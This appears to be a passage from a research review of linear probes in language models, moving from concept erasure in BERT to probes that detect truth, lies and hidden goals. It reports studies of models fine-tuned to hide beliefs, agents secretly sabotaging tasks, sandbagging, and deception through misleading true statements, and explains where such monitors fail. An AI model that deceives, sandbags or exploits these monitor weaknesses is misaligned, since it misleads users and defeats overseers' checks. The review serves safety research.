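*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M on grammatical tasks, but only to edits that replace a value. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses erasure to test a more specific hypothesis. It studies a stage in training when a small language model chose the wrong one of two names more often than chance. A linear probe could read whether a name had already appeared, and this information might have caused the mistake. If so, removing its direction should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and to 0.230 when the researchers subtracted four times as much. Random directions had almost no effect. The model's choices therefore depended on this direction, but not in the way the hypothesis predicted.

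*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that removing one direction sometimes strongly affected which language a model wrote in but did not completely erase the language's identity, so the direction was only part of how the model represents language. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that removing meaning from a sentence's hidden state hardly changed its similarity to the hidden states of sentences with the same syntax. Removing syntax did reduce the similarity between paraphrases, perhaps because syntax includes information about which noun goes with which verb. It may therefore be impossible to erase a grammatical label without erasing some of the meaning.

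Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy avoids unnatural hidden states because it uses gradients at the model's ordinary ones. It remained positive late in training for parts of speech and dependency relations in Pythia-1B. This means the training loss was still sensitive to small changes along the directions for these categories, though it does not show what a large change would do.

### Would other labels do the same damage?

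Erasing a label gives little evidence about whether the model's own groups match it. On the ring of hues, the average hidden states of the six colour bands point in six directions around a plane, and LEACE can make these averages equal only by moving every hue to (0, 0). It would make exactly the same edit if the bands were rotated, so erasing either set of bands would damage the network's output equally.

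In BERT too, a different tag set might remove much the same information and do as much damage as the 12 tags. Elazar and colleagues also erased single distinctions, such as nouns against everything else, using the same number of INLP rounds. With hidden words, erasing the distinction for determiners reduced performance by 5.9 points, for prepositions and similar words by 3.6, and for conjunctions by 2.7. Erasing it for nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs or numerals reduced performance by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, little more than erasing random directions, which reduced it by 0.9 or less. BERT might therefore rely mainly on a coarser division between function words and content words. One could test this by erasing only that division and checking how much of the damage remains.

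But the pattern has another possible explanation. English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is a determiner nearly identifies it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands of candidates. The size of the loss depends on how much a label helps to guess the word, and BERT could group words in the same way in both cases.

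## True and deceptive statements in language models

Misjudging whether BERT groups words by part of speech has few practical consequences, but mistakes about truth and deception could do more harm, because many researchers want to use probes to flag a language model's lies while it works. Running a probe takes far less computation than using a second language model to check everything the first one writes, and a probe might detect a lie that leaves no sign in the text. But a probe that responds to something else, such as whether the model is following instructions, could miss lies or flag honest answers.

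### The case for a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran simple true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", through Llama 2 models. They recorded the hidden state at the full stop and trained linear probes on it. They preferred difference-of-means probes, whose weights are the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones.

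True statements are often also likely ones, so a probe trained to detect truth could learn likelihood instead. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log probability Llama gave the statement was 0.85. For the negated versions it was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" Llama still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false on datasets where true statements tended to be unlikely. Truth probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations in the two larger models. The hidden states therefore contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

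Marks and Tegmark also intervened. They asked Llama to label translations as TRUE or FALSE and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

(D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

A value of 1 means that Llama labels the edited false statements TRUE as confidently as real true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. The direction from logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified translations about equally well.

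This is good evidence that Llama uses something along that direction. But the difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the same test, despite being a poor guide to truth in general. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the translations. When two labels match this closely in the test data, an intervention can succeed using either label's direction.

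A language model may learn a truth direction because it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on text that grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false statements linearly, which helped it predict what came next.

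### Why early probes failed on negation

Earlier truth probes had failed to generalise to negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on affirmative statements in a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. On scientific facts, a topic missing from the training data, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate. On negations of those facts they were 37% to 41% accurate, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

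Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found out why. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the hidden state for a statement on topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μᵢ is the topic's average. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones. The product τp is another XOR-type combination, like a disc's colour in Othello.

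A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. It fails on negated statements for the same reason as in the worked example of cross-condition generalisation. Its accuracy on them is at chance if t_G and t_P are equally long, and it is usually wrong if t_P is longer. Bürger and colleagues avoid this by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Negations made up only a small share of Levinstein and Herrmann's training data, which may be why adding them helped so little.

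The new probe was 94% accurate on unfamiliar topics, about the same as ordinary logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. But in role-play scenarios where a Llama model had a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent hiding termites, the probe correctly classified 95% of the clear lies and honest replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The probe was less accurate, at 75%, on statements joined by "and" or "or".

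Another approach, contrast-consistent search, looks for truth without labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a probe that gives one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Any rule that picks one statement from each pair satisfies this condition, whether or not it tracks truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and found that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. They expected future methods without labels to have similar trouble, for example in distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is playing.

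### What newer probes achieve

By 2026, researchers were testing probes on models that act as agents or have learned to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. They checked that each model stated the belief in its written reasoning and denied it in its answers. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, this fell to 0.50 to 0.65 (chance is 0.5). A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

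A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did much better in *Telling FIBS* with more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a false statement that the model had enough information to identify as false. In many conversations, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or falsely. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many words at once.

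They tested it on agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some of the agents also had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, the best probe detected side-task steps with an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the agent's hidden states can reflect its secret instructions, which the text monitor did not see. But the instructions alone cannot explain the probe's score, because the steps an instructed agent took before it began the side task counted as harmless.

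Another test removed differences in wording by having two fine-tuned models give the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie for one and honest for the other. The probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, so it must have used information in the hidden states that is not in the wording of the denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report strong results in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' detectors had struggled. The early failures on negation are therefore no reason to think that probes cannot detect lies, but it is still unclear what a probe that succeeds on one set of lies has learned to detect.

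### Truth or compliance?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes with labels that usually accompany truth. They had language models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, and compared the answers with those of the default assistant. In this first test, the prompt alone gives the label away, because every false answer follows a character prompt. They therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character prompt.

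In three further tests, truth conflicts with another label. In one, the false answer is more likely than the true one. In another, the character privately believes the false answer. In the last, only the false answer follows the formatting instructions. For example, if the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, the choice is between the true answer "(13)" and the correctly formatted "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

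| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
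| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the four older probes tend to rank a false answer that follows instructions above a true answer that does not, even though all five probes seem to detect falsehood well in the first column. The new probe's perfect score for compliance is unsurprising, because its training data included instructions to answer questions incorrectly. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence, because it was not trained on these characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three rival-label tests but scored only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

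These scores also depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if it agrees with the beliefs of the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety, since a false answer can harm users whether or not the character believes it. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails their test but may be measuring something just as systematic.

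A probe can also score far below chance while the truth remains easy to decode. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma 2 9B on a game in which it should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those trials cannot distinguish them. With rivals, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the two must add up to 1.

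The probe trained on ally trials had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The first probe failed to generalise across conditions, and its training data could not determine what it measured. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the secret bit, it may only be decoding a copy of the input.

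### Clues in the text and the task format

A monitor is most useful when the text does not already reveal the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Some of the hidden states came from text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt requesting it or reasoning that mentioned it. Filtering out this text lowered the probes' AUC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

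The study also trained models to show the behaviour without describing it. On these models, the AUC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74. The sandbagging probe was barely better than chance on these models, where a monitor that reads text would also have little evidence to use. Training may have changed the models in other ways too, so the filtering result is more direct evidence that probes rely on text.

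Probes for malicious requests can depend on individual words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. The probes' scores still carried information, since reversing their answers would give an AUC above 0.90. This suggests that the remaining cues pointed to the opposite label. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, found that existing deception probes often flag harmless sarcasm and recited text as deceptive.

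A probe can also detect the format of a task rather than its content. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning: deductive, inductive and abductive (finding the best explanation). The examples of each kind came from a different test collection with its own style. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the hidden state from the collection, the number of answer options and the response length, and subtracted its predictions from the hidden state. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

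They conclude that the probe had detected only format. The original score is not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because the probe could have learned to recognise the collections instead. But the fall to chance is not evidence against such modes. The deductive, inductive and abductive questions each came from a different collection, so subtracting the effect of the collection makes the average hidden states for the three kinds of reasoning practically equal. As with LEACE, a linear probe then has almost nothing left to use, whether the original difference came from format or reasoning.

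Separating the two would require questions of every kind in every format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly does this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. It varies context and format in a two-by-two design and finds that the probes mostly respond to the structured layout typical of benchmarks.

### Which features does the model use?

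Removing confounds from the data helps identify what a probe detects, but not what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this distinction in *Decodability is Not Causality* for the truth direction t_G of Bürger and colleagues. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as True or False, and took the hidden state at layer 20 just before the answer.

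They broke this hidden state into parts with a sparse autoencoder, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the chess network:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which says how strongly the feature is present in this input. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which only a few are active at a time. If w is the probe's direction, the probe's score is approximately

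w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of w·dᵢ, which shows how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The second uses how much a small change in fᵢ would change the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", averaged over many statements.

The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and lists of other lengths overlapped by 11% to 14%. Two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but most of the features closest to the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

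They then ablated groups of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the hidden state, and counted how often the answer flipped between True and False. Removing 16 features that were on both top lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered True or False every time, so the edits did not simply break it. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only ones, but the gap was smaller (12.2% versus 8.5%).

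Removing the whole truth direction, t_G, flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction does affect them. The problem is judging a feature by its alignment alone, which ignores how active it is. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

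It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one run with 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. This is partly because the model had originally answered True 710 times, but the rates also differ, with 12% of the True answers changing and 4% of the False ones. The features may therefore partly encode a tendency to answer "True", whatever the statement. The model also did not lie consistently, since 40% of its answers were correct despite the instruction to lie. Tiwari and colleagues note that their results come mainly from one model, layer and autoencoder, and do not show that these features implement deception in general.

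### When a correlate is enough

A monitor may not need to detect deception itself. A probe could help to catch harmful behaviour by responding to something that reliably accompanies it, as a smoke detector helps to catch fires by responding to smoke. This could work whether or not the model uses the information that the probe detects. The probe's complexity also matters less here, because the aim is to predict behaviour and not to describe how the model organises information.

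Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a language model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could partly identify these failures, but adding directions to the hidden states in 29 different ways did not correct them. A probe for whether an answer was correct could still help to decide when the model should decline to answer, because it had an AUC of 0.610 on new questions, better than five other measures of uncertainty.

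Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one of several auditing tools, which requires only a moderate correlation with lying or other misbehaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage results support this hope well, at least for agents instructed to sabotage. The strong hope is that a detector could justify a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability.

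Even if a probe only has to detect something correlated with deception, that correlate must be present in the cases that matter and rare enough elsewhere. A probe that detects whether a model is following its instructions will work when lying breaks those instructions, but will fail when they call for lying. A probe that relies on words associated with misbehaviour will fail when a model misbehaves without using them. A truth probe may also miss deception that involves no false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive in this way by making misleading statements.

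False alarms matter more when lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier study had set its probe's threshold, and found that the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers, not 96%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would catch about 73 of them and flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each only triggers a quick second check, but not if each stops the model's work.

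A probe that detects only a correlate of lying cannot show that a model is not lying. If a model denies having a goal and the probe does not flag the denial, this supports the denial only if the probe would have flagged a lie. To test that, researchers need models they know are lying, and they can know this only for lies that some other method can already detect.
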